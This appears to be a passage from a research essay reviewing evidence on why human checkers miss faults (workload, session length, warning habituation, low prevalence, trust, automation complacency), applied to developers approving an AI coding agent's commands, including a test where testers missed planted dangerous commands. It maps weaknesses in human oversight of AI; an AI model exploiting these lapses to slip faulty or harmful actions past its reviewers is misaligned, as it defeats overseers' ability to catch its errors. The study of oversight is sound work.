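The best-known workload figures come from a large medical centre in Houston. Gorbach (2013), in *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, analysed a year in which 50 pharmacists verified 1,887,751 medication orders and staff reported 92 errors. Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely* gives the rates by workload, from the version that a journal published in 2015:

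| Orders verified per pharmacist per shift | Reported errors per 100 shifts |
|---|---|
| 100–200 | 2.58 |
| 201–400 | 8.44 |
| More than 400 | 11.11 |

Errors per shift would rise with volume even if pharmacists were equally careful with every order, so errors per order is a more useful measure. It has to be estimated from the table. Between the first two bands, whose midpoints are 150 and 300 orders, volume doubles and errors rise 3.3-fold, so errors per order rise by a factor of about 1.6. Between the middle and top bands, errors rise by a factor of 1.3 and orders rise by at least as much, from 300 to more than 400, so errors per order don't rise further. This estimate assumes that the same number of pharmacists worked in each kind of shift.

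The 92 errors came from voluntary reports and amount to 4.87 per 100,000 orders. In Cina's study, where observers counted the misses, pharmacists let through about 750 faulty doses per 100,000. Filling a dose and verifying an order are different tasks, but a gap of roughly 150-fold suggests that most misses in Houston were never reported. Busy staff may also report a smaller share of errors, in which case the true effect of workload is larger than the table shows.

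*Illumination and errors in dispensing* reports an overall error rate of 3.39% across 10,888 prescriptions from five pharmacists. Each pharmacist's error rate varied linearly with the number of prescriptions that day. However, this rate combines the mistakes pharmacists made with their failure to catch them, and a high workload could affect either.

Grasha's 2001 experiment is the main evidence that higher volume does not lower the catch rate. According to ISMP, neither workload nor time on shift affected pharmacists' ability to detect and correct 95% of the artificial errors. Pharmacy Times' *Mental Errors in the Pharmacy* (2002) reports that pharmacists in Grasha's research were more prone to mistakes when workload was low, and when it dropped from high to low, because boredom and a broken rhythm made it hard to focus.

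Spare time may explain the conflict. In the worked case above, going from 60 prompts to 120 doesn't lower the catch rate, because the developer still has time to read each one properly. If Grasha's busiest pharmacists still had enough time to compare every label with its prescription, extra orders would not have lowered their catch rate either. ISMP's summary doesn't give the workloads, so this is a guess.

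Experience may also matter. In an experiment on detecting dispensing errors, high mental workload was associated with lower detection among students but not among working pharmacists. This would fit the decline among Reilley's college-aged participants. But Sokolovskaya's fully qualified radiologists still missed more at double speed, so experience probably helps only when reviewers have enough time to use it.

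### Attention over a session

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether reviewers find a defect less often when it comes later in the review. They asked 106 people to review five short files of Java code, with one defect in the first file and a different one in the last. They swapped those two files for some participants.

One defect was a missed boundary case. According to the documentation, customers at membership level 2 and above should get a discount, but the code gave it only to those above level 2. Reviewers found this defect in 34 of 56 cases (61%) when it was in the first file and in 18 of 50 (36%) when it was in the last. The other defect was a missing "break" statement, which made the program continue into instructions it should have skipped. Reviewers found it in 26 of 50 cases (52%) when it was in the first file and in 24 of 56 (43%) when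 it was in the last, a difference that could be due to chance.

Fregnan and colleagues conclude that position affected how often participants found one defect, but they detected no effect for the other. Each participant had one defect in each position, so the results can also be compared within participants. Fifty participants found exactly one of the two defects, and 34 of them found the one in the first file. A split that uneven would be unlikely if position made no difference, so the effect may well extend to both defects.

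It is less clear that declining attention was the cause, because the last file also got less time. Participants had it on their screens for 6.1 minutes on average, compared with 8.6 for the first. The review covered roughly 250 lines and had no deadline, so the reviewers themselves chose how to divide their time. About three quarters of them said afterwards that file position had not influenced whether they found the defects.

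The same researchers examined 219,476 proposed changes to open-source Java projects. Files that appeared later in a change received fewer review comments, even after the analysis controlled for the number of changed lines and whether the file was a test. A comment doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer caught an error, but the pattern is consistent with the experiment.

In radiology, session length seems to matter. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes an analysis of five sets of readings. As sessions went on, the catch rate fell in two of the five, and false alarms became rarer in two. Readers may have shifted their criterion, requiring more evidence before calling something abnormal. Sets of 27 to 50 mammograms did not show the decline, and with 27 mammograms the catch rate rose. The largest effect came from 100 chest CT scans, but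 each scan contained many more images and the researchers had limited the time for each one, so the effect of a long session can't be separated from that of too little time.

Grasha's finding that time on shift made no difference seems to contradict this, but time since the last break is probably a better measure, because a pharmacist six hours into a shift may have just come back from lunch. Pharmacy Times also reports that pharmacists detected fewer of their own mistakes the longer they had worked continuously on one activity, and it recommends a short break or a change of task before checking.

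### Habituation to repeated requests

Web browsers have produced the largest data sets on how people respond to repeated warnings. When a browser can't confirm a website's identity, it shows a security warning, and the user can leave or continue. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million warnings of several kinds in Chrome and Firefox.

In Chrome, 56% of certificate warnings were for certificates from an issuer that the browser did not trust. Users continued past 81.8% of these, and about half of the clicks to continue came within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 18% of the warnings. Users continued past 57.4% of those, and half of the clicks came within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt see this difference as a sign of warning fatigue, but they also suggest that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work, while a site with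 an untrusted issuer shows the warning every time.

Many identity warnings are false alarms, and continuing past one may be the right decision, so neither percentage is a miss rate. Warnings about malware and fake login pages are nearly always correct, so continuing past one of those is nearly always an error. Users of the standard browser versions did so 7% to 23% of the time, so they heeded at least three quarters of these warnings. Design also affects whether people heed a warning. When Google later redesigned Chrome's identity warning, the share of users who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

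Researchers have to follow the same people over time to show habituation directly. In a three-week experiment, 102 students installed and ranked Android apps from a store the researchers had built. Before each download, a page listed the permissions the app requested. The students had learned to refuse any app that requested one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had passed a quiz on them. They refused 87% of the dangerous apps at first and 64% by the end.

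The students saw fewer than five permission pages a day, so neither a shortage of time nor a long session is a likely explanation for the drop in refusals. Seeing the same page repeatedly probably made them less attentive. The refusal rate fell to 55% among students whose page always looked the same, but only to 76% among those for whom the researchers varied its appearance. Both groups had the same opportunity to learn that the apps were harmless, so that learning probably doesn't explain the difference. For the students with the unchanging page, the upper limit on the likelihood ratio of an approval fell from 7.7 to 2.2.

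Habituation can also spread from one message to another. In a separate online experiment, people who had seen many ordinary notifications paid less attention to a single security warning afterwards, and the effect depended on how similar the two looked. A coding agent's permission prompts usually look much the same whether the command lists files or deletes them. Anthropic's paid testers also caught fewer of the planted commands after seeing about 50 prompts.

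### Whether there is a safe limit

None of these studies establishes a workload or reading speed above which checking stops working. The Houston researchers found the most errors in shifts with more than 400 orders per pharmacist, but Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* (2015) reports that they wanted further studies to identify a safe maximum per hour. Kemerer and Paulk tested an existing recommendation of 200 lines an hour, and their result doesn't show that reviews suddenly get worse above that rate.

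CM Crossroads' *Largest case study code reviews ever* recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time, 400 at most, and reading fewer than 500 lines an hour. Its evidence is that reviewers found fewer defects per line in larger changes. But larger changes may also contain fewer defects per line, for example when a developer renames a function throughout a program, so the drop doesn't prove that reviewers missed more. Shull and Seaman plotted NASA's inspection data to look for natural thresholds and found no obvious ones.

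Differences in reading time also give reason to expect a gradual decline. The checker needs a minimum time to make the relevant comparison for each item. A command that lists files might need two seconds, and one that deletes branches on a shared server might need a minute. As the time per item shrinks, the checker first fails on the items that take longest to understand, while still handling the simple ones correctly. The average catch rate may then fall only slightly, even though the checker has already stopped catching faults in the most complicated commands.

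## Why rare errors are missed more often

Checkers miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, even when they have plenty of time for each item. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where prevalence is the share of items that are faulty. Caruso and colleagues note that across many experiments, miss rates have risen from 10% to 30 or 40% when researchers lowered only the prevalence. Suppose 500 of 1,000 items are faulty and a checker misses 10% of the faults, or 50. If only 10 items were faulty, the same miss rate would mean one missed fault, but with the low-prevalence effect the checker would miss three or four.

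Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which a person looks for a target, such as a tumour or a weapon, in an image.

### Stopping sooner and wanting more evidence

Someone searching an image has to decide whether each item they look at is a target and when to stop looking. According to the leading account of the effect, when targets are rare, searchers stop sooner and shift their criterion, requiring more evidence before they call anything a target.

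In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) had 141 students look for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. The catch rate minus the false alarm rate averaged 56 percentage points when half of the displays contained a T, but 40 points when only a tenth did. When Ts were rare, students who searched longer before answering "no T" did much better, with a correlation of 0.79. The extra time probably helped, since the students had to examine the letters more or less one by one, though a correlation can't prove it.

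*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) summarises eye-tracking studies showing that people often miss rare targets because they never look directly at them. When people do look at one, they are more likely to dismiss it than they would be if targets were common. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that airport screeners often spend only about six seconds on an image. Stopping a second early could therefore leave part of a crowded bag unexamined.

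The criterion can also shift in tasks that involve no searching. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) showed people one white blood cell at a time, in the centre of the screen, for two seconds, and asked whether it was a blast cell, a possible sign of leukaemia. The participants were 25 novices and 21 other people, most of whom worked in medical laboratories. When the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20% and participants learned after each answer whether it was right, both groups required more evidence before saying "blast".

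Outside the laboratory, people seldom learn that they missed something, yet many models of when people stop searching assume that such feedback makes them search longer. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, found that the time it takes to find targets also affects when people give up. A code reviewer who finds only obvious faults might therefore learn to stop early, because every fault they know about turned up quickly.

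### Cancers slipped into a clinic's normal work

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested whether experts show the effect in their ordinary work. They assembled 100 mammograms (breast X-rays), 50 with a visible cancer and 50 from women who had no sign of cancer for at least two more years. Over nine months, they added these cases under fictitious names to the screening work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case while reading it.

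Nine months later, six of the radiologists each read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. Half of the cases they saw there had cancer.

| | Clinic, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 2.7 | 6.1 |

The last row is calculated from the first two, counting a normal report as an approval. A normal report was much weaker evidence of health in the clinic than in the laboratory, although the mammograms were the same. The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not.

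The 15 cancers missed in the clinic were detectable. All six laboratory readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The main weakness is that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that any rival explanation must account for radiologists doing worse when they believe they are treating real patients, which makes poor motivation unlikely. This is persuasive about motivation, but interruptions and time pressure in the clinic could also have raised the miss rate. The researchers could not add many cancers to the clinic's cases without the radiologists noticing, and a laboratory test at 1% prevalence would have required thousands of healthy cases.

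The comparison also has smaller problems. Only one radiologist read each case in the clinic, so the 30% miss rate is for the whole practice, whereas the 12% is an average over six radiologists. Those six had done 41% of the clinic readings, and the same pattern held among them. Some of the cancers came from older mammograms that a radiologist had originally read as normal. This may have raised the miss rate in both settings, but it doesn't explain the gap between them.

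A change of criterion alone also doesn't fit the numbers perfectly. If the radiologists had told cancer from healthy tissue as well in the clinic as in the laboratory, a criterion strict enough to miss 30% of cancers should have led them to flag about 10% of healthy cases. They flagged 20%. The difference could be chance, since there were only 50 healthy cases, but the radiologists may also have been somewhat worse at telling the two apart in the clinic.

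Wolfe (2016) suggests in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that rarity might cause perhaps half of the misses in breast screening. That is plausible if the clinic's other disadvantages were small, but the experiment can't establish it.

### How consistent the effect is

In July 2026, Caruso and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence (1% to 30%) with a medium one (40% to 60%).

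When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one. This criterion shifted by g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46), where Hedges' g expresses a difference in standard deviations and the minus sign means people wanted more evidence. The shift was larger when the gap in prevalence was larger. People mostly kept their ability to tell targets from other things, as the change in sensitivity was not reliably different from zero (g = 0.13).

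One comparison found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. Lyu and colleagues gave both groups the same blood cells and found a smaller shift among the professionals. Expertise may weaken the effect, but neither result suggests that expertise removes it.

Feedback after every answer was associated with a shift almost one standard deviation larger than the shift without feedback. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that "nothing here" was right, which teaches people that targets are rare. Experiments with constant feedback may therefore overstate the effect in workplaces where people rarely learn whether they were right.

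Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which is a sign of publication bias. Caruso and colleagues think differences in study design are the likelier cause, and argue that unpublished results would be unlikely to overturn the finding. They are probably right about the direction of the shift, but its size is less certain, especially as fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

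Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data on rarer targets from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, since players had had less practice with them. These rates are for each kind of item, so a checker who regularly finds ordinary faults may still miss an unusual one.

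Dewis and colleagues propose a different cause. Long runs without a target are dull, so people's minds wander. They had 60 people search for a T in 1,420 displays, and after a quarter of the displays asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In statistical models that included mind wandering, target prevalence often added little to the prediction of misses. The researchers conclude that mind wandering explains much, but not all, of the effect.

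Two findings count against mind wandering as the main cause. First, people could not know in advance whether a display would contain a target, so if rarity made their minds wander, it should have done so equally on displays with and without one. But rarity clearly raised reports of mind wandering only on displays with a target. Perhaps finding the target made people more likely to say they had been concentrating. Second, people made more false alarms when their minds wandered, which suggests a loss of sensitivity, but the meta-analysis found no reliable loss when targets were rare.

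### When missing faults is the best decision

Signal detection theory can show what a checker should do as faults become rare. Suppose the checker's impression of how faulty an item looks is a number x. This number is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for sound items and d′ for faulty ones. The distance between the means, d′, is the checker's sensitivity.

The checker should reject an item when approving it has the higher expected cost:

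P(faulty | x) × cost of an escape > P(sound | x) × cost of a false rejection

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the item is faulty are p / (1 − p), where p is the base rate, multiplied by how much likelier the impression x is from a faulty item than from a sound one. The checker should therefore reject when this likelihood ratio exceeds

β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of an escape)

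For these two distributions, the likelihood ratio exceeds β when x is greater than d′/2 + ln β / d′. The share of faulty items above that point is

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − ln β / d′)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below the given value. The false rejection rate is Φ(−d′/2 − ln β / d′). The table gives the best possible decisions for a checker with d′ = 2.

| Base rate | Cost of an escape / cost of a false rejection | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
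|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 84% | 16% | 5.3 |
| 1% | 1 | 10% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| 1% | 50 | 75% | 9% | 3.6 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 31% | 0.6% | 1.4 |

If missing a fault and rejecting a sound item are equally bad, the best catch rate falls from 84% to about 10% when the share of faulty items falls from 50% to 1%. In 1,000 items with 10 faults, a checker who kept the criterion suited to the 50% rate would catch eight faults but reject about 157 sound items. The criterion suited to the 1% rate catches only one fault but rejects fewer than one sound item on average, so it is the better choice even though it misses nine faults.

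Approving a faulty action and rejecting a sound one seldom do equal harm, and the harm may fall on different people. A developer who rejects a sound command is affected at once, because the agent stops and the work takes longer. If the developer approves the deletion of shared branches, colleagues may lose their work. Missing rare errors can therefore be rational for the checker even when it is bad for the system. Suppose a missed fault does 50 times as much harm as a false rejection, but the checker feels both equally. In 1,000 items with 10 faults, the checker's errors will do as much harm as about 450 false rejections. If the checker used a criterion suited to the actual harm, the total would be about 220.

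People do not follow the formula exactly. The radiologists' catch rate fell from 88% to 70%, far less than the table's fall from 84% to 10%, possibly because they regard a missed cancer as much worse than a false alarm. Their error rates in the clinic would be the best choice if a miss were about 80 times as bad as a false alarm, but the same calculation for the laboratory gives a factor below two. The difference may be partly because no patient was at risk in the laboratory, but the radiologists probably also adjusted only partway to the change in prevalence.

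In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets improved detection of the rare ones. But prevalence had a stronger effect than reward when the two pulled in opposite directions, so simply telling checkers that missed errors have serious consequences may not be enough. The low-prevalence effect has generally been hard to reduce, as *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes in introducing one possible remedy.

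### When rarity makes people reject more

Rarity can also have the opposite effect, leading people to count more things as what they are looking for. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%. These students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue. Neither telling students that blue dots would become rarer nor offering them money for consistent answers prevented this.

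In one of the experiments, participants acted as members of an ethics board and read 240 proposals for scientific studies. After unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. In a review, the checker would reject on less evidence as faults became rare, so the false rejection rate would rise. The catch rate might rise too, but mainly for borderline faults.

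According to a review by Lyu and colleagues, concept change is most robust when people get no feedback, do not know the base rate and have no clear standard for what counts as a target. People who get feedback after each answer or know that targets are rare usually show the low-prevalence effect instead. People who keep answering "no" without feedback can conclude either that targets are rare or that they are missing some, and may suspect the latter if they are unsure of the standard.

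The results between these extremes are weaker. Without feedback, neither novices nor professionals changed their criterion significantly when blast cells became rarer. Caruso and colleagues describe Wolfe's large online study of skin lesions, which found the low-prevalence effect with feedback and a weak concept change without it.

People can also keep a criterion after the conditions that produced it have changed. Some of the blood-cell participants first did a block with feedback, in which blast cells were rare by the end. Blast cells then made up half of the images again, but the feedback stopped. Both novices and professionals in this group kept requiring a lot of evidence to call a cell a blast through all 120 images. A developer used to a reliable agent might similarly be slow to adjust if an update made its faults more common.

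### From X-rays to commands and code

All 62 comparisons in the meta-analysis used medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes or letters. Reading a command differs from inspecting these in several ways.

A developer can read a one-line command in seconds, so stopping early mostly means approving it without reading it. The criterion probably matters more than stopping early. The blood-cell task is a better comparison than the mammogram task because participants judged a single item in plain view. Checking an identity document is closer still, since it involves comparing two things. *You shall not pass*, which studied the detection of fake IDs, reports that people accepted mismatched faces more often when mismatches were rare.

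A long code change is more like an X-ray, because the reviewer has to decide where to look and when to stop. But a radiologist usually knows what a tumour looks like, whereas a reviewer may look straight at a faulty line and not see that it is wrong. In the model above, this lowers d′, which makes rarity more damaging. If misses and false alarms count equally, a fall in the base rate from 50% to 1% lowers the catch rate of an optimal reviewer from 93% to 49% when d′ is 3, and from 69% to practically zero when d′ is 1. When faults are rare, reviewers may therefore most often miss the ones they have to work out rather than recognise on sight.

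Feedback probably affects command approval and code review differently. After a developer approves a command, it runs and usually nothing visibly breaks. This resembles an experiment in which almost every feedback message confirms that "no fault" was correct, so reviewers are likely to miss rare faults more often (the low-prevalence effect). With finished code, the standard for rejection is less clear and a silent defect may take weeks to appear. Reviewers might then start to reject work over minor matters as serious faults become rarer. A reviewer could even show both effects, objecting to variable names while overlooking a missing security check.

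Anthropic's test with paid testers fits the low-prevalence effect, because each session contained only one planted dangerous command and few testers rejected it. But the test had no comparison group that saw dangerous commands often, so habituation or the artificial setting could also explain the result. An experiment could measure how much of the failure is due to rarity by showing two groups of developers the same dangerous commands, which would make up 1% of prompts for one group and 50% for the other.

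## How trust in the producer changes the check

A checker who believes that a producer is rarely wrong has less reason to look closely at its work. Checking an item pays when

believed base rate × catch rate × loss per escape > cost of looking

The left side is the loss the checker expects to prevent by looking. It depends on the checker's estimate of the base rate, which may differ from the true rate.

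Suppose a careful look at a command takes a developer 30 seconds and catches 75% of faults, and each faulty command that gets through costs an hour of repairs. If the developer believes that 2% of commands are faulty, looking saves 0.02 × 0.75 × 3,600 = 54 seconds per command on average. Suppose also that the developer holds this belief as firmly as if they had seen one fault in 50 commands. Every further command without a visible fault then lowers the believed base rate:

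| Record so far | Believed base rate | Expected saving from looking | Cost of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 fault in 50 commands | 2% | 54 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 1 fault in 90 commands | 1.1% | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 1 fault in 200 commands | 0.5% | 13.5 seconds | 30 seconds |

After 40 sound commands, reading the next one saves barely more time than it takes, and after 150 it wastes time. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the developer is right to stop reading them, because reading 1,000 commands carefully would take more than eight hours and prevent less than four hours of repairs.

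Problems start when the producer changes. Suppose an update to the agent raises the share of faulty commands to 5%. Looking would now save 135 seconds per command, but the developer has stopped looking and learns of a fault only when it does visible damage. If every fault does so immediately, the developer will see about two in the next 40 commands. The record will then be 3 faults in 240 commands, or 1.25%, and looking will be worth the time again. If only half of the faults ever become visible, reaching 1.25% will take about 120 commands, six of them faulty. The record may also have understated the fault rate from the start, because a checker who looks less finds fewer faults.

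An unfamiliar task can cause the same problem even with the same producer. Suppose 950 of 1,000 commands are routine and sound, while 5 of the 50 unfamiliar ones are faulty. The overall base rate is still 0.5%, so reading every command takes more time than it saves. But reading only the 50 unfamiliar ones takes 25 minutes and saves almost four hours. A developer who relies on the agent's overall record would skip those too.

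### Colleagues with a good record

A checker who trusts a colleague may find the same errors with less effort, or may catch fewer errors. The effect could also depend on the type of error. Asare and McDaniel (1996), in *The effects of familiarity with the preparer and task complexity*, studied auditors who review a colleague's working papers. They distinguished classification errors, in which the preparer judges a sampled item wrongly, from conclusion errors, in which the preparer draws the wrong conclusion about the whole population of items. A reviewer can often test a conclusion by reading the papers, but may have to go back to the original item to find a classification error. Reviewers who trust the preparer seem most likely to skip that extra work.

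In Chromium OS code reviews, the number of changes an author had previously submitted made no significant difference to whether reviewers found a security defect (p = 0.33). Paul and colleagues had thought that reviewers might examine experienced authors' changes less closely and so miss more defects. Every change in this comparison contained a defect, so the result bears on whether trust lowers the catch rate, not just on whether it saves time.

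This is some evidence that a good record does not lower the catch rate, but the number of earlier changes is only a rough measure of reputation. The statistical model also controlled for review length. If reviewers hurried through trusted authors' changes and missed more defects as a result, those misses would appear as an effect of shorter reviews, not of the author's experience.

Knowing a colleague may help a reviewer find defects in their code. Each earlier review between the same author and reviewer raised the odds of finding the defect by about 1%. Paul and colleagues suggest that two people who regularly review each other's code learn each other's typical mistakes. Reviewers who had often reviewed the same file also found more defects. By contrast, reviewers who had done more reviews overall found fewer, perhaps because they were tired or had less time for each review. Familiarity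 with a particular person's mistakes therefore seems to have a different effect from long practice at approving changes. A developer could also learn an AI agent's typical mistakes, although an update might make that knowledge out of date.

### Automation that works steadily

When people supervise a machine that seems to work, they often monitor it too little to notice its failures. Researchers call this automation complacency. In one of the classic aviation experiments, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had 24 adults operate a flight simulation. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand, while a program monitored four gauges and corrected malfunctions. When the program missed a malfunction, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

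Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions. For some participants, the program caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9. On average, both arrangements left people the same number of malfunctions to find. The groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but participants with the changing program did better in every later one. They soon caught more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while participants with the steady program still had a low catch rate.

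Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in total. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting a program's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When watching the gauges was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently in both cases.

That last result fits the effort calculation, because looking at the gauges takes little effort when there is nothing else to do. Two other results fit it less well. A program that misses 7 malfunctions in 16 gives people much more reason to look than one that misses 2, yet participants with the less reliable steady program caught no larger share of its misses. With only about six people in each of these subgroups, though, a real difference could have gone undetected. Participants who monitored the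 gauges poorly also showed no measurable advantage in tracking or fuel management over those who monitored them well.

Later experiments with similar tasks made failures far rarer and tested whether people would notice a single failure over three sessions. People were much worse at monitoring the system when it was as reliable as real systems are, and they got worse as they gained experience with it. The low-prevalence effect may explain part of this, since a consistently reliable system also gives people very few failures to find.

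### Drafts and suggestions from AI

A monitoring program acts by itself, whereas many AI systems produce a draft or suggestion that a person must accept. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether primary care physicians would correct errors in AI-written replies to patients. Physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous messages on average, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. At that rate, a correct message could be at most 1.5 times as likely to be approved as an erroneous one.

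According to the medical information service epocrates, 13 to 15 participants failed to deal with the errors adequately, which suggests that only about 20 physicians took part. It also reports that they sent 35 to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. So in roughly three cases in ten, a physician edited the draft but left the error in. A log of edits would therefore have been poor evidence that physicians had caught the errors.

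Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe, so trust may well have contributed to the errors they missed. But they might have missed similar errors in drafts from a nurse or a colleague, and only a comparison with human-written drafts could show how much trust in AI contributed.

In everyday work, health professionals often decline to use AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the logs of 75 professionals at a New York health system and found an overall usage rate of 19.4%. As with the plans that Claude Code users reject, the unused drafts don't show how many errors the professionals caught.

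The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that shows how strongly a wrong suggestion can affect experts. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
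|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is a lower limit on the catch rate, because a radiologist could reject the suggestion and then choose another wrong rating. Even so, the radiologists were clearly capable of doing better. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the ten correct suggestions, because every participant saw them. A wrong suggestion might have misled people almost as much if no correct ones had come before it.

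Reviewers may also trust AI-written work because of how it looks, even before the producer has a track record. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis argues that a reviewer can often detect a human programmer's mistake by thinking differently from the author, whereas AI-written code looks plausible even when it is faulty. The argument makes sense, but Spinellis offers no measurements. An experiment could separate trust in the producer from the effect of the code's appearance by giving reviewers the same faulty code and telling only half of them that an AI wrote it.

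### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If people accept wrong suggestions because they never form their own opinion, making them decide first should help. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 30 practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, then 60%, then 50%, and finally none.

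Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before answering. The other half answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last.

The AI was always wrong in the last block, and there were only two possible answers, so the 58% is also the catch rate. The rates for the earlier blocks are less obvious, because accuracy combines two kinds of decision:

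accuracy = AI reliability × share of right advice accepted + (1 − AI reliability) × catch rate

If participants had accepted 84% of right advice and rejected 58% of wrong advice throughout, their accuracy would have been 81% in the first block and 58% in the last, as it was in the experiment. The decline in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that they became worse at checking. But they had good reason to reject more advice as the AI deteriorated, and the two accuracy figures show no sign that they did.

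Judging first did not help. In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the recommendation were right in 52% of cases, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. This difference could be due to chance, since the reported averages and spreads, with 24 people in each group, give a p-value of about 0.09. The experiment is much better evidence that judging first brought no large benefit than that it did harm.

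The participants who judged first were often right before they saw the advice, and the problem was that people then gave up correct answers. Their initial answers did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, and in the last three blocks those answers were more accurate than the ones people gave with the AI's help.

The claimed accuracy of 96% may explain why. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the odds that the AI is the one that is right are

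(0.96 × 0.20) / (0.04 × 0.80) = 6

so anyone who believes the claim should usually defer. If the AI is right only half of the time, the same calculation gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the physician. Deciding first gives the physician an opinion of their own but no new information about which of these situations they are in. Participants' confidence in their initial answers fell over the blocks although their accuracy did not, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that they doubted themselves when they should have doubted the system.

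Other research does find that the order matters. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports that clinicians were more likely to defer to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. But less deference helps only if the suggestions people stop accepting are mainly wrong. Judging first might work better when people have a realistic idea of how reliable the AI is.

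The heart-sound experiment was also limited to a single task, without a patient to examine. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the image of a different recording as a further sign of malfunction, so they could not separate the effect of this mismatch from the effect of the wrong advice.

### How quickly trust follows reliability

People adjust their trust in a machine when they can see whether it was right, but slowly and unevenly. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified ships with an automated adviser. After each ship, the students learned the right answer and estimated the probability that the adviser's next answer would be correct. The adviser's reliability changed without warning in nearly all conditions. On average, the students' estimates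 moved towards the true reliability, but they lagged and never fully reached it. The adviser's most recent answer influenced the estimates particularly strongly.

The researchers compared several models of how people might form these estimates. A simple one is

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (latest outcome − old estimate)

where the outcome is 1 if the adviser was right and 0 if it was wrong. The model that fitted best overall runs a slow and a fast version of this rule side by side. It normally uses the slow estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold. In one condition, the average learning rates were 0.03 and 0.35, and the threshold was 0.31.

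With these numbers, someone who believes the adviser is 90% reliable lowers the estimate only to 87% after one error. A second error in a row triggers the switch and drops the estimate to 38%, but a single correct answer then brings it back to 85%. The slow estimate takes about 23 outcomes to move halfway to a new level of reliability. A checker who follows this pattern would become very suspicious after a run of errors but would soon trust the adviser almost as much as before.

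These are averages, and individuals differed a lot. For 83% of the students, one of the models clearly fitted best. Among them, a model with no learning was the best fit for 7% to 47%, depending on the condition. The 47% came from the condition in which reliability fell only from 90% to 70%, and only for 40 ships.

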